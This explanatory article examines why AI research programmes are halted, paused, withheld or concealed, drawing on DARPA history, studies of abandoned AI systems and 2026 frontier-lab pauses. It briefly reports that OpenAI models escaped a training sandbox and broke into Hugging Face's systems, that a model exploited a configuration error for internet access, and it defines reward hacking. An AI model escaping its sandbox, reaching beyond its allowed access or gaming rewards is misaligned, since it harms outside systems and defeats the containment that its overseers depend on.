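# Why organisations halt or conceal powerful AI research programmes

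## What counts as halting or concealing an AI programme, and who decides

Governments, agencies and companies have stopped, shelved and hidden work on artificial intelligence (AI) since the field began in the 1950s, for reasons ranging from cost to fear of the technology. IBM, whose researchers had helped to found the field, lost interest in it around 1960, and an internal report strongly opposed broad support for AI, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

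IBM made its choice quietly and set no date for a return, while OpenAI announced its halt and ended it within weeks. Such different cases are easier to compare with consistent terms for what happened and a clear idea of who had the power to make it happen.

### Stopping, withholding and hiding

A programme is a funded line of research with a budget, staff and a manager. It is larger than any one model or product, so a company can drop a model and keep the programme that produced it. A halt is any decision to stop work on a programme. It is a pause if the people who make the decision plan to restart the work, and a cancellation if they do not.

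Whether a halt is a pause or a cancellation depends on the plan for resuming, not on how long the halt lasts. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, postponed the first stage of training for its latest model from November to January. He said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with progress on safety by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This pause had a date and a condition, but a pause with neither can become a cancellation without any announcement.

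Halts are often partial. IBM, for example, continued its work on checkers and chess. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, it continued smaller training runs, tests and work on products for customers, Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Readers can therefore learn little from the announcement of a pause unless they know which work stopped.

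An AI system can be cancelled at any stage, from the first plans to after it is in use. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of abandoned AI systems, combined cases from a public repository of AI incidents with a survey of practitioners. The study needed both because the repository mostly covers systems that had reached deployment, while the survey also included systems that their makers dropped earlier. The public record overrepresents late, well-publicised cancellations, since a project that a manager ends at the planning stage may leave no public trace.

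Non-release differs from a halt because the organisation keeps a finished or nearly finished system but does not give outside users access. OpenAI makes this distinction in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which mentions pausing internal training and, separately, holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The paper also divides a model's life into research, then internal deployment (in which employees use the model for practical work), then external deployment. A model that is never released can still do useful work for its owner, and outsiders may learn less about it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers released models, but it covers internally used models only in some cases and for some risks.

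Concealment means that an organisation continues work, or has results from it, and does not tell outsiders. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra but did not conceal it, because it named the model publicly. A model that nobody outside the organisation has heard of is both withheld and concealed.

### The technical terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. Because lawmakers need a more stable standard, the legal definitions that OpenAI follows in its governance framework use compute thresholds, meaning set amounts of calculation.

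An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act over many steps, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. An agent might, for example, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Because an agent can act, it can do damage while its developers are still testing it.

Much of the recent trouble has involved reinforcement-learning training, which OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes as a method that uses feedback to improve how models behave. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as repairing a faulty program. A scoring system rates each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. But the model may find a way to score highly without doing what its developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

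Developers run this kind of training in a sandbox, which is meant to keep a model from reaching outside systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes a sandbox as an isolated software environment where engineers can run security tests or examine unsafe code under controlled conditions. Like other software, a sandbox can have flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped one through such a flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

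### Who decides

When an organisation stops a programme, it usually gives a public reason, the stated reason. OpenAI gave two for its August pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026): the Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might cross the company's highest danger threshold for cyberattacks. Both may well be true, but they are not necessarily why the decider (the person or body with the power to stop the programme) acted. To judge that, outsiders have to know who the decider was and what they stood to gain or lose.

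Six kinds of decider come up again and again. Their incentives follow mostly from the post they hold, though individuals differ.

A **legislature** controls public money and can forbid work by law. Its members share credit for a success with many colleagues, and the success may come after they have left office. Waste and scandal can hurt them sooner, because an opponent can use a failed programme in the next campaign. They lose little by cancelling a programme unless it employs their voters.

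Officials at a **funding agency** gain when research serves the agency's mission, and they have to answer to the legislature when it does not. The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, provided most of the American support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s. J.C.R. Licklider, one of the officials who ran that spending, defended it by arguing that AI was a key to advanced command-and-control systems. The National Research Council describes how a programme at the Stanford Research Institute drew substantial criticism when its funder's expectations changed, even though its researchers had built a robot called Shakey and made lasting advances in planning and machine vision.

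The **programme manager** runs the work from day to day and probably has the most to lose relative to what he or she could gain. If the programme succeeds, the manager may get a promotion, while the organisation gets the profits or the new weapon. If it ends in scandal, the organisation will usually survive, but the manager's career may not. Recommending cancellation is also risky, though, because the manager may lose his or her job when the programme ends.

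In a company the formal power tends to sit with the **executive**. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is unusually explicit about this. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, which includes accepting whatever risk remains after safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders appoint its members and can decide without it. The framework also contains a rule fixed in advance: if a model reaches the "Critical" level of danger, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Such a rule is an attempt to settle the question before the pressure of the moment arrives, though the final decisions still belong to the same leaders. (In August 2026 OpenAI said that it would revise the framework.)

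An executive gains revenue and standing from success and loses both from a public disaster. At an incumbent, a firm whose existing product the new technology might replace, even success may reduce sales of that product.

A **board** of directors can overrule the executive. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board may reverse a decision or order a different course. The board of the company's Irish subsidiary has its own oversight role for the European Union. Directors have a stake in the organisation's long-term value and share the blame if they ignore a warning. But they see only what the executive shows them or what they know to ask for, and they often see it late.

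A **security service** decides who may know about a programme. It gains from a lead over foreign rivals, which may last only while the programme stays secret, and it loses from a leak. A hidden success can be worth as much to it as a public one, or more, whereas a company earns little from a success it cannot sell or talk about. A security service therefore has reason to hide and continue a programme that an executive might cancel.

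### A simple decision rule

A rough rule captures most of these choices. The decider continues if

pB − c − qL > 0

Here p is the chance that the programme succeeds, B is what the decider gains if it does, and c is what the decider spends to carry on to the next review. The chance of serious harm is q, and L is what the decider loses if that harm happens. Harm to other people counts only to the extent that it affects the decider, through lawsuits, lost customers, a ruined career or a bad conscience.

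The rule does not include money already spent, and a small enough c can outweigh considerable doubt. In 1955 four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop on AI at Dartmouth. Robert Morison, one of the foundation's directors, was sceptical, but the foundation still gave them $7,500.

The value of q depends on what counts as serious harm, and even one company can use two standards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its later governance framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The same programme will look at least as risky under the lower threshold.

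These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose p = 0.2 and q = 0.05. The organisation has B = 100, c = 10 and L = 40. Its manager has B = 20, c = 1 and L = 100. Society has the same B and c as the organisation, but the harm to society, if it comes, is 1,000.

| Whose interests | pB | c | qL | Score | Would stop once q passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation | 20 | 10 | 2 | +8 | 25% |
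| Its manager | 4 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 3% |
| Society | 20 | 10 | 50 | −40 | 1% |

Society would want the programme stopped. A chief executive acting in the organisation's interest would continue it, even though everyone else can expect to lose from it. The manager would stop it, but to protect a career rather than because of the 1,000. A halt that serves the public is therefore weak evidence that anyone ordered it for the public's sake.

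Suppose instead that the harm to society is only 40, the same as the organisation's own loss. Society's score rises to +8, but the manager's numbers stay the same, so the manager still stops. This time the halt comes too early, and society loses a programme worth having. The same rule produces both mistakes because the decider's stakes differ from everyone else's. A nervous manager can also fail to stop when society would want a halt. If the harm is again 1,000 and its probability is between 1% and 3%, even this manager carries on.

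Concealment reduces L, the amount the manager would lose from a disaster. If secrecy halves L from 100 to 50, the manager's score rises from −2 to +0.5 and the programme continues, even though it is no safer.

The rule leaves out two things that matter in practice. The first is the effect of repeated reviews. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. More reviews give more chances to stop, but they also make each cost look small. If p is the chance of eventual success and stays at 0.2, the organisation in the example passes every review, spending 10 each time for an expected benefit of 20. After five reviews it has spent 50 for the same expected benefit. To avoid this, the decider has to subtract the later costs from B at the start.

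The rule also ignores the losses that stopping can cause. If cancelling would mean losing a job worth 3, a manager will continue at a score of −2, because that is the smaller loss. It is hard to tell how large such losses are in real cases. OpenAI says that pausing its training put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom's Greek-language report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). That is plausible, but OpenAI said so while arguing for common standards that would spare cautious companies this disadvantage, so it had a reason to stress it. Amodei likewise called Anthropic's six-week delay a significant concession. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced it, WPXI reported. The rise gives no sign that investors disliked the delay, but it cannot show that they liked it, because it was one day's trading in a company that had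 joined the stock market eleven days earlier, and Amodei's essay that day dealt with much else.

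## Why AI projects are abandoned: what incident records and surveys show

Organisations that stop AI work seldom explain the decision in full, and few researchers have tried to count the reasons. *To Build or Not to Build?*, by Shreya Chappidi and Jatinder Singh, tries to count them using incident reports and a survey of practitioners. Ethical concerns played a part in almost all the public cases and money in very few, but the practitioners seldom mentioned ethics and mostly described technical problems, shortages and changes of plan.

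### Six kinds of reason

Before looking at any cases, Chappidi and Singh searched academic papers, journalism and industry reports for reasons an organisation might drop an AI system or decide not to build one. They started with 48 sources, found 32 more by following citations and added 80 from narrower searches. They then sorted the reasons into six categories.

Ethical concerns include discrimination, invasion of privacy, misinformation, misuse and lost jobs. Stakeholder feedback means that objections from users, employees, campaigners or the people affected were themselves a reason to abandon the project, for example because the organisation feared for its reputation. Legal concerns include data protection, copyright and liability. Development problems are technical, such as too little data, no reliable way to check the system's answers, or a model that performs badly. Organisational dynamics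 include changed priorities, weak support from leaders and a lack of customer demand. Resource constraints are shortages of money, computing power, expertise or time.

One cancellation can count under several categories, and the counts do not show which reason mattered most. In Italy, for example, the builders of an algorithm for teachers' transfers lacked technical expertise, so nobody could evaluate the system properly, which eventually led to its cancellation. The case involved both a shortage of skill and the technical failure that resulted from it.

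### The public cases and the survey

For the public cases, Chappidi and Singh used the AIAAIC Repository, a database to which the public contributes reports of harms and controversies involving AI. It had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched the field describing the organisation's response for words such as "suspension", "scrapped" and "withdrawal", which left 143 entries. They read these and removed 52 because the incident did not involve an AI system, or because the organisation had only changed the system or had later brought it back. The remaining 91 cases date from 2016 to 2025, and in 77 of them the system was already in use when the organisation abandoned it.

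The survey recruited practitioners through LinkedIn, Slack, mailing lists and workshops. Of the 36 people who completed it, 28 had relevant experience. Those 28 described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned, five that went ahead although the respondent thought they should not have, and 23 that they considered justified. The paper's summary table combines the 12 and the five into a group of 17, but only the 12 are evidence of why organisations stop. The last column below counts them separately.

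| Reason | Public cases, paper's text (of 91) | Public cases, paper's summary table (of 91) | All survey cases (of 17) | Abandoned survey cases (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 81 | 3 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | 48 | 45 | 8 | 6 |
| Legal concerns | 38 | 37 | 1 | 1 |
| Development problems | 26 | 23 | 14 | 11 |
| Resource constraints | 4 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Organisational dynamics | 3 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

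The contrast is large, but the figures are rough. The paper's text and its summary table give different figures for four of the six categories, and for organisational dynamics one figure is more than three times the other. The paper also gives two different sets of reasons for the abandonment of one surveyed project, a tool for finding business contacts.

The survey is also very small. Three of the 12 abandoned projects (25%) involved ethical concerns. Even if the 12 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. The sample was not random, because respondents volunteered and chose which projects to describe.

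The five projects that went ahead show which problems an organisation was willing to accept. In one, a practitioner warned that a tool for extracting details from leases might hallucinate, or produce false information, but the client still wanted to try an AI solution first.

A larger set of interviews also points to causes inside organisations. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, asked 65 experienced data scientists and engineers why AI projects fail, according to Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail*. They concluded that the biggest cause was a mismatch between the goals of the main people involved. The 80% in the headline is less useful here, because 65 interviews cannot establish a failure rate and failed projects are not always cancelled.

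Practitioners' knowledge is limited too. An engineer may know that a model performed badly without knowing whether that was why an executive cancelled the project. People may also find it easier to report that a project ran out of time than that it discriminated against someone. The survey is therefore better evidence of the problems a project had than of why it was cancelled.

### Why scandals leave better records

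The AIAAIC Repository exists to document harm, so a system usually enters it because somebody complained. An ethical concern is therefore almost a condition of entry, and a share of 81 in 91 would be likely whatever usually leads organisations to cancel AI projects.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this selection effect can be. Suppose organisations cancel 1,000 AI projects, and ethical concerns contribute to 50 of the cancellations. If reporters learn about 40% of these 50 but only 0.5% of the other 950, the public record will contain 20 cancellations that involved ethical concerns and about five that did not. Ethical concerns will then appear in 80% of the recorded cases, even though they contributed to only 5% of all cancellations.

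Selection also hides some of the reasons for abandonment in cases that become public. Reporters can test a chatbot and publish its worst answers, but few get to see the project's budget. Chappidi and Singh acknowledge that outside reports may miss resource constraints and organisational dynamics. Their count of four resource cases among 91 systems is therefore probably too low, even for those systems.

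An organisation's own statement does not always settle why it abandoned a project, as Stanford University's Alpaca shows. Stanford researchers made this chatbot in March 2023 by further training a small Meta model on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) reported in *Alpaca* that the data and the training run cost less than $600. When five of them compared its answers with the OpenAI model's without knowing which was which, Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. They also warned that it often hallucinated and could produce well-written misinformation. The researchers closed the public demonstration on 21 March, days after the release, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023).

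Chappidi and Singh note that critics faulted Alpaca for misinformation, but mistakenly present its owner as mentioning only the cost of running it. Stanford's statement cited both "hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters". The news site Futurism quoted the statement in an article that Chappidi and Singh list as a source, and its reporter treated safety as the more important reason. The reporter for AI Business' *That Was Fast* also put the filters first and described cost as a further factor. The statement itself does not rank the two.

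It also contains a third reason: the researchers felt that the demonstration had mostly achieved its goal of making their work accessible. Under the decision rule, little of the benefit B was left to gain, so a modest bill or risk could have been enough to end it. The researchers knew about the hallucinations when they released Alpaca and judged the release worthwhile anyway, which makes it less likely that hallucinations alone changed their minds. They closed only the demonstration, and the source code stayed public for other people to build on.

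### How public pressure ends a system

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 public campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful. When the paper was written, 24 of the algorithms had lost at least one organisation as a user or had disappeared altogether, and the other 16 were still in use.

They divide these campaigns into six stages, which can repeat or come in a different order. In the first, **discovery**, the public learns that an algorithm exists or that it does harm. Critics then gather evidence (**diagnosis**) and spread it (**dissemination**). The algorithm's owner responds to the critics (**dialogue**) and chooses whether to repair the algorithm, drop it or leave it unchanged (**decision**). The last stage, **death**, covers the aftermath, including any compensation and any reuse of the technology.

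An organisation can abandon an AI project within days of a public complaint. In May 2023 National Public Radio reported that the US National Eating Disorders Association had dismissed its helpline staff after they decided to form a union, and that it planned to direct people to a chatbot called Tessa. Five days later an activist published screenshots in which Tessa gave advice that could trigger an eating disorder, such as counting calories. A vice-president of the association accused her of lying and later withdrew the accusation. Within two days of the screenshots, the association announced it would shut Tessa down.

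Other campaigns took years. Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that governments used on people who might not know about them. In Pittsburgh, the public learned about a predictive policing trial only after it had run for more than a year. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were also easier to drop than algorithms that other work depended on. Going to court was slow and expensive. The lawyers who challenged Idaho's algorithm for allocating home care spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time.

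Publicity could end even an established system. For four years, Oregon's Department of Human Services had used a tool to predict child maltreatment. Two weeks after the Associated Press published a critical story about the tool, the department decided to stop using it. The tool was presumably no more dangerous than before, but its managers now had more to lose by keeping it (in the decision rule, L had risen while q stayed the same). Officials may also have learned something new from the story, so fear for their reputations may not be the whole explanation.

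Most owners who abandoned an algorithm did so without an order from a court or regulator. Few publicly explained why, and those who did often cited the harm. Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholder pressure or financial forecasts also played a part in some cases, but they had only public documents. They also chose cases partly because plenty of documents existed, which strengthens the selection effect. Their six stages therefore describe well how a public campaign works, but cannot be used to estimate how often such campaigns lead to cancellation.

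### Abandoned systems often return

Some of the 52 entries Chappidi and Singh removed concerned systems that had stopped only in one place or temporarily. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued to run them in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme but years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants but kept the rest. Many of the survey respondents also thought their organisations would return to dropped projects, for instance if they had more staff or time.

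PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen, outlasted the loss of a prominent customer. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using it, the company behind it changed its name to Geolitica. The company had contracts with dozens of other American cities, many of them previously undisclosed. In 2023 SoundThinking, another police technology company, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property and has maintained versions of the software. Johnson and colleagues still count PredPol as abandoned, because their definition requires only that one customer gave it up.

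A cancelled project can be revived even when everyone involved regarded the decision as final. Neither study gives a rate of revival, so the claim that it happens often rests on examples, but there are good reasons to expect it. The data and code usually survive a cancellation, which lowers the cost c of a second attempt. Removing a disputed feature can reduce the risk of harm, and a new name may reduce the damage to the owner's reputation. Government-funded speech research also resumed after a cancellation, once conditions had changed.

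### What carries over to frontier research

Most of the surveyed projects were modest tools, such as one that summarised notifications for software engineers. The project closest to frontier research was an attempt to build a large language model in-house to compete with industry. The organisation abandoned it after evaluating the model. The respondent listed too little data, weak performance, expensive training, scarce computing power and customers who did not want the product, but no ethical concerns.

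The same respondent said it was easier to buy an existing tool or pay someone else to build one, and the option of buying from outside contributed to three of the 12 abandonments. This reason applies much less to a frontier company, which sells the models that other organisations buy when they give up on their own. A frontier company may also find a model harder to drop once many products depend on it, as the owners of deeply embedded algorithms did.

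Most of the systems in the public cases caused trouble after their owners had put them to use. A frontier model can cause trouble during training or testing, as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face showed, so an unreleased system can also cause a public scandal. Johnson and colleagues caution that their six stages may not fit recent generative and multi-purpose AI.

The selection effect carries over better to frontier companies, because it depends much more on who has the information than on the technology. Outsiders know little about such a company's budget, test results and internal disputes beyond what it announces. When it gives safety as its reason for a halt, cost or disappointing results may also have contributed without appearing in any public record. The survey gives reason to check for this in each case, but its sample of 12 mostly small projects is too limited to show how likely it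 is.

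## Cost, schedule and missed promises

Many halts caused by high costs or poor results are missing from the public record. Government research is a partial exception, because agencies have to justify their spending to legislators and their budgets, targets and reviews often survive. These records show a common sequence in which someone makes a bold promise to win money, the funder turns it into milestones, an official decides the work has fallen short, and the funder ends the work or moves the money elsewhere.

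In two well-documented American cases, a speech programme in the 1970s and a driverless vehicle in the 1980s, the researchers arguably met their targets and still lost their funding.

### From a promise to a milestone

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organisations in "much less than 25 years". The historian Thomas Haigh quotes him in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, and explains that the field needed such promises because AI research required large, expensive computers and produced little that companies could sell. The field's health depended on convincing a few rich sponsors that a spectacular success was close.

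For most of the 1960s the sponsors attached few conditions. Project MAC, a computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives, according to the National Research Council. Under Lawrence Roberts, who became director of DARPA's computing office in 1969, AI became a formal programme with its own budget line. Officials and members of Congress could see what AI cost, and DARPA had to defend the figure. The leading universities kept most of their money, but they had to write more interim reports and show more tangible results.

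AI research is poorly suited to this kind of oversight. Its aims, such as building a machine that learns, are easy to state in everyday language but do not define how to measure progress. Managers and researchers can agree on precise tests only through deliberate effort.

### Speech Understanding Research

In 1971 Roberts started a programme called Speech Understanding Research, although a National Academy of Sciences committee had advised against it. According to Roberts, the committee's chairman, J.R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, said it would be impossible to make a computer understand human speech. Existing systems required speakers to pause between words. Roberts wanted a system that could follow continuous speech from any speaker, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

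Roberts's advisers, who included J.C.R. Licklider and the AI pioneer Allen Newell, proposed a much easier goal: a system that could recognise 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund another five. The main groups were at Carnegie Mellon University, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) and two companies, Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) and the System Development Corporation.

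Five years later Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems, HARPY and HEARSAY-I, and BBN demonstrated a third. SRI and the System Development Corporation had built a system together, but nobody tested it. HARPY came closest to the original goals and may have exceeded them. The National Research Council is unsure because DARPA and the researchers had not worked out the full details of the tests when the programme began.

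A target of a 1,000-word vocabulary doesn't specify how hard the task is. A system that has to consider all 1,000 words at every point in a sentence has a far harder job than one with a strict grammar that allows only ten words to come next. If nobody has decided beforehand how strict the grammar may be, supporters and critics can look at the same score and disagree about whether the system passed.

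DARPA was in roughly that position. Some researchers and some of DARPA's own managers believed the programme had failed. DARPA ended it and did not fund the second five years.

People who knew DARPA's speech research programme gave different reasons for the cuts to it. Roland and Shiman (2002) write in *Strategic Computing*, a history of DARPA's later AI work, that George Heilmeier, the agency's director from 1975 to 1977, cut speech research drastically when it failed to reach its benchmarks. Licklider said that the project had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". Other observers blamed the milestones, which they thought DARPA had imposed before the field was mature enough.

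Licklider was not neutral, since he had helped to set the target and Heilmeier later drove him out of the agency. But his explanation fits what else is known about Heilmeier, who wanted research that the armed forces could use. In terms of the decision rule, HARPY may have shown that p, the chance of technical success, was reasonably high. It did little to raise B, because a laboratory system that handled 1,000 words in a quiet room was of little immediate use to a commander.

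Roberts, who made the promise, had left DARPA by the time the results came in. Heilmeier, who now had to decide, had less reason to protect a predecessor's project, and ending it fit the stricter standards he was trying to impose. He might have kept a clear success, but the unsettled tests made it easier for a sceptical director to call the result a failure.

### How speech research came back

Other funders continued speech recognition research because they expected different benefits. Haigh explains in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that IBM was losing business to makers of smaller computers and saw speech recognition as a possible new market for its large mainframes. Its researchers used statistics instead of rules of grammar and trained their system on large amounts of text, including 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself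 in antitrust cases. By 1984 the system could handle 5,000 words, but a mainframe needed all night to process each sentence.

DARPA returned to large-scale speech research that same year. This time its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance, and DARPA ran annual evaluations with the National Bureau of Standards. The results were harder to dispute, and the groups quickly copied the methods that worked. Some critics thought the evaluations discouraged researchers from trying very different approaches.

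The history of the speech recognition company Dragon Systems shows how long the benefits of a cancelled programme can take to appear. Its founders, James and Janet Baker, were graduate students at Carnegie Mellon during the first DARPA programme. They calculated how likely words were to follow one another, while most of their colleagues tried to give the computer knowledge about the speaker and the subject. After finishing their doctorates in 1975 they went to IBM, but grew impatient with what they saw as its reluctance to develop simpler products. In 1979 they joined an Exxon subsidiary, but Exxon left the speech business less than three years later.

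The Bakers founded Dragon in 1982. The company survived on custom projects, simpler products and government contracts, including a series from DARPA that began in 1986. In July 1997 it released Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which could transcribe continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. IBM released a competitor in August, and the two companies sold more than 75,000 copies by the end of the year.

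The National Research Council traces Dragon's software directly to the programme DARPA had ended. That is fair, although IBM and Exxon also paid the Bakers' salaries for several years, and some of the mathematics came from outside AI. Their student research took more than 20 years to lead to the product, and faster computers helped make it possible. An official who estimated p over a five-year grant could reasonably have put it near zero, though over 25 years it was evidently much higher.

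### ALPAC, Mansfield and Lighthill

DARPA judged its own speech programme, but in three other well-known cases the pressure to stop AI work came from outside the office that ran it.

Machine translation lost its American funding first, after a damning report in 1966 from the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency had sponsored this scientific panel to investigate progress in the field. Military sponsors had been early supporters of machine translation, and researchers relied on so few of them that one bad review could endanger the whole field. The usual explanation, that funders lose faith because the technology disappoints, seems broadly right in this case.

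Missed promises are a much weaker explanation for the Mansfield Amendment. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Senator Mike Mansfield added a provision to a defence bill that limited the Defense Department to research with a "direct and apparent" use in specific military work. He and his supporters were worried about the military's power, including its influence over universities, and had not concluded that AI was failing. Congress repealed the provision the following year, according to Roland and Shiman, but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply. Roberts recalled that his office had to take on more development work to make its spending easier to defend. The department also transferred several basic research programmes in computer science to the National Science Foundation.

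Haigh dates the restriction on DARPA to 1973. The National Research Council's date for the original amendment is probably more reliable, because the Council gives the law's number and the day it passed.

The **Lighthill report** appeared in Britain in 1973. The Science Research Council, a public funding body, had asked Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician with no expertise in AI, to survey the field. He supported practical work on industrial automation and research into how the brain works. He opposed funding the more ambitious attempt to combine the two in a general science of machine intelligence, and was especially critical of robotics. He argued that AI's successes came from the methods of older disciplines.

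Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the council commissioned Lighthill's report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, Britain's most important centre for AI. If so, the people who wanted the cut had decided on it before Lighthill started writing, and his report supplied the stated reason. Read alone, the report looks like an independent assessment that led to cuts.

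The effect of Lighthill's report in America is harder to establish. The Defense Department responded by setting up a panel to assess DARPA's AI work, according to the National Research Council. The panel included leading AI researchers and raised some of the same questions as the report. DARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI, the builder of the robot Shakey. But Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, said the report "didn't affect this country".

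Heilmeier may have needed little persuading. As DARPA's director he put six questions to everyone who proposed a project, including what was new about the idea, how to measure success and what the "mid-term exams" would be. He complained that AI researchers wanted a cashier's booth in the Pentagon. Before he arrived, about 60% of the computing office's money went to basic research and 40% to applied work. Under him the shares roughly swapped while the total stagnated, so basic research lost about a third of its funding. The office survived, so this was a redirection rather than a general halt.

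### Strategic Computing

In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program, on which it planned to spend $1 billion over ten years. Japan had begun its own ambitious computing project, and American researchers had warned that it might overtake the United States. Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, mainly wanted to strengthen basic technology, but DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would want to know what it was buying. According to the Good Science Project, a science-policy group, people at the time did not think Kahn's programme could be sold in Washington, so Cooper built the proposal around three military systems. The army would get a self-driving vehicle, the air force an electronic assistant for pilots and the navy a system to help manage battles.

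The promise that won the money also created a timing problem. The three systems were supposed to use advances in computer vision, planning and hardware that other researchers in the programme had yet to make. But DARPA started everything at about the same time, and contracts were so slow that much of the basic vision research began after work on the vehicle. The vehicle had to perform in public in May 1985, but three of the vision research groups, at General Electric, Honeywell and Columbia University, had no contract until well into 1986.

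At a conference in 1984, Yale professor Drew McDermott imagined what might happen if the programme collapsed, start-up companies failed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He noted that some people already called this possibility the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war. Haigh recounts this in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM.

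The first big cuts were made to reduce the federal deficit and had nothing to do with the programme's results. In December 1985 President Reagan signed a law that required automatic spending cuts. He exempted military personnel and missile defence, so other defence research absorbed more of the cuts. Between January and July 1986 the budget of DARPA's computing offices fell from $244.5 million to $169.4 million.

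By Roland and Shiman's figures, Strategic Computing received about $407 million from 1985 to 1988, three-quarters of the $545 million in the original plan. Part of the 1985 shortfall arose because DARPA transferred some projects to the missile defence programme, so not all of it was lost research. Even so, any judgement of what Strategic Computing failed to deliver should take into account that it never had the budget its promises were based on.

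### The autonomous land vehicle

DARPA hired the defence company Martin Marietta to build the driverless vehicle, a white, eight-wheeled box about ten feet tall with a video camera in front. Its software looked for the edges of the road in each image, calculated a path between them and steered along it. The first test was originally due in November 1985, but DARPA added an earlier one in May, perhaps to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. The vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, slower than most people walk. DARPA still claimed that this was 100 times faster than any previous autonomous vehicle.

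Driving turned out to be much harder than the engineers expected. Shadows, patches of asphalt and dirt on the road confused the software, which could work one day and fail the next. No method of following a road worked everywhere. One required flat ground, and another worked on hills but not on curves.

The test dates made these problems harder to solve. The milestones were meant to show Congress that the technology was advancing, but Martin Marietta could not risk an embarrassing public failure, so its engineers had a reason to avoid the newest technology. The company used equipment it could buy immediately and wrote software for the particular test it had to pass. One subcontractor's program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so it could not be tested in a car park. University researchers were supposed to use the vehicle for their own experiments, but the company was too busy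 preparing demonstrations.

In November 1987 the vehicle passed its test, averaging 14 kilometres an hour when the target was ten. The next day, DARPA officials and researchers met at the site to review the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the company's efforts but called the project "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones, ended development and kept the vehicle for experiments, though few researchers wanted to use it. The first phase had cost more than $13 million, and keeping the vehicle and its supporting projects would have cost another $5 million to $6 million a year. In April 1988 DARPA cancelled what was left, days after Clinton Kelly, the official who had promoted it most actively, left the agency.

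The army had no requirement for robotic combat vehicles, so passing a test did not save the vehicle project. One officer objected that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white. The navy's system fared better. Naval staff helped to develop it, and by 1987 they routinely used it to monitor their ships. It could do in 90 minutes a job that usually took them 15 hours. Both projects belonged to the same programme and suffered the same budget cuts, so their different outcomes suggest that having a customer mattered a great deal.

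Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987, thought that AI lacked the ideas and computing power to advance quickly, and that the agency should spend its modest budget on fields that were already advancing. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon recalled showing him three years of measurements and being told that he saw no improvement because he saw no new ideas. They had just had a bad review, so their account may be unfair. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford researcher, thought Schwartz had treated him fairly. The office's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989.

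Strategic Computing as a whole never formally ended. Schwartz stopped separating its money from the rest of his budget, and DARPA moved its attention to high-performance computing. Roland and Shiman conclude that its leaders chose to "sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet". This spared them from explaining to Congress why the machines they had promised did not exist.

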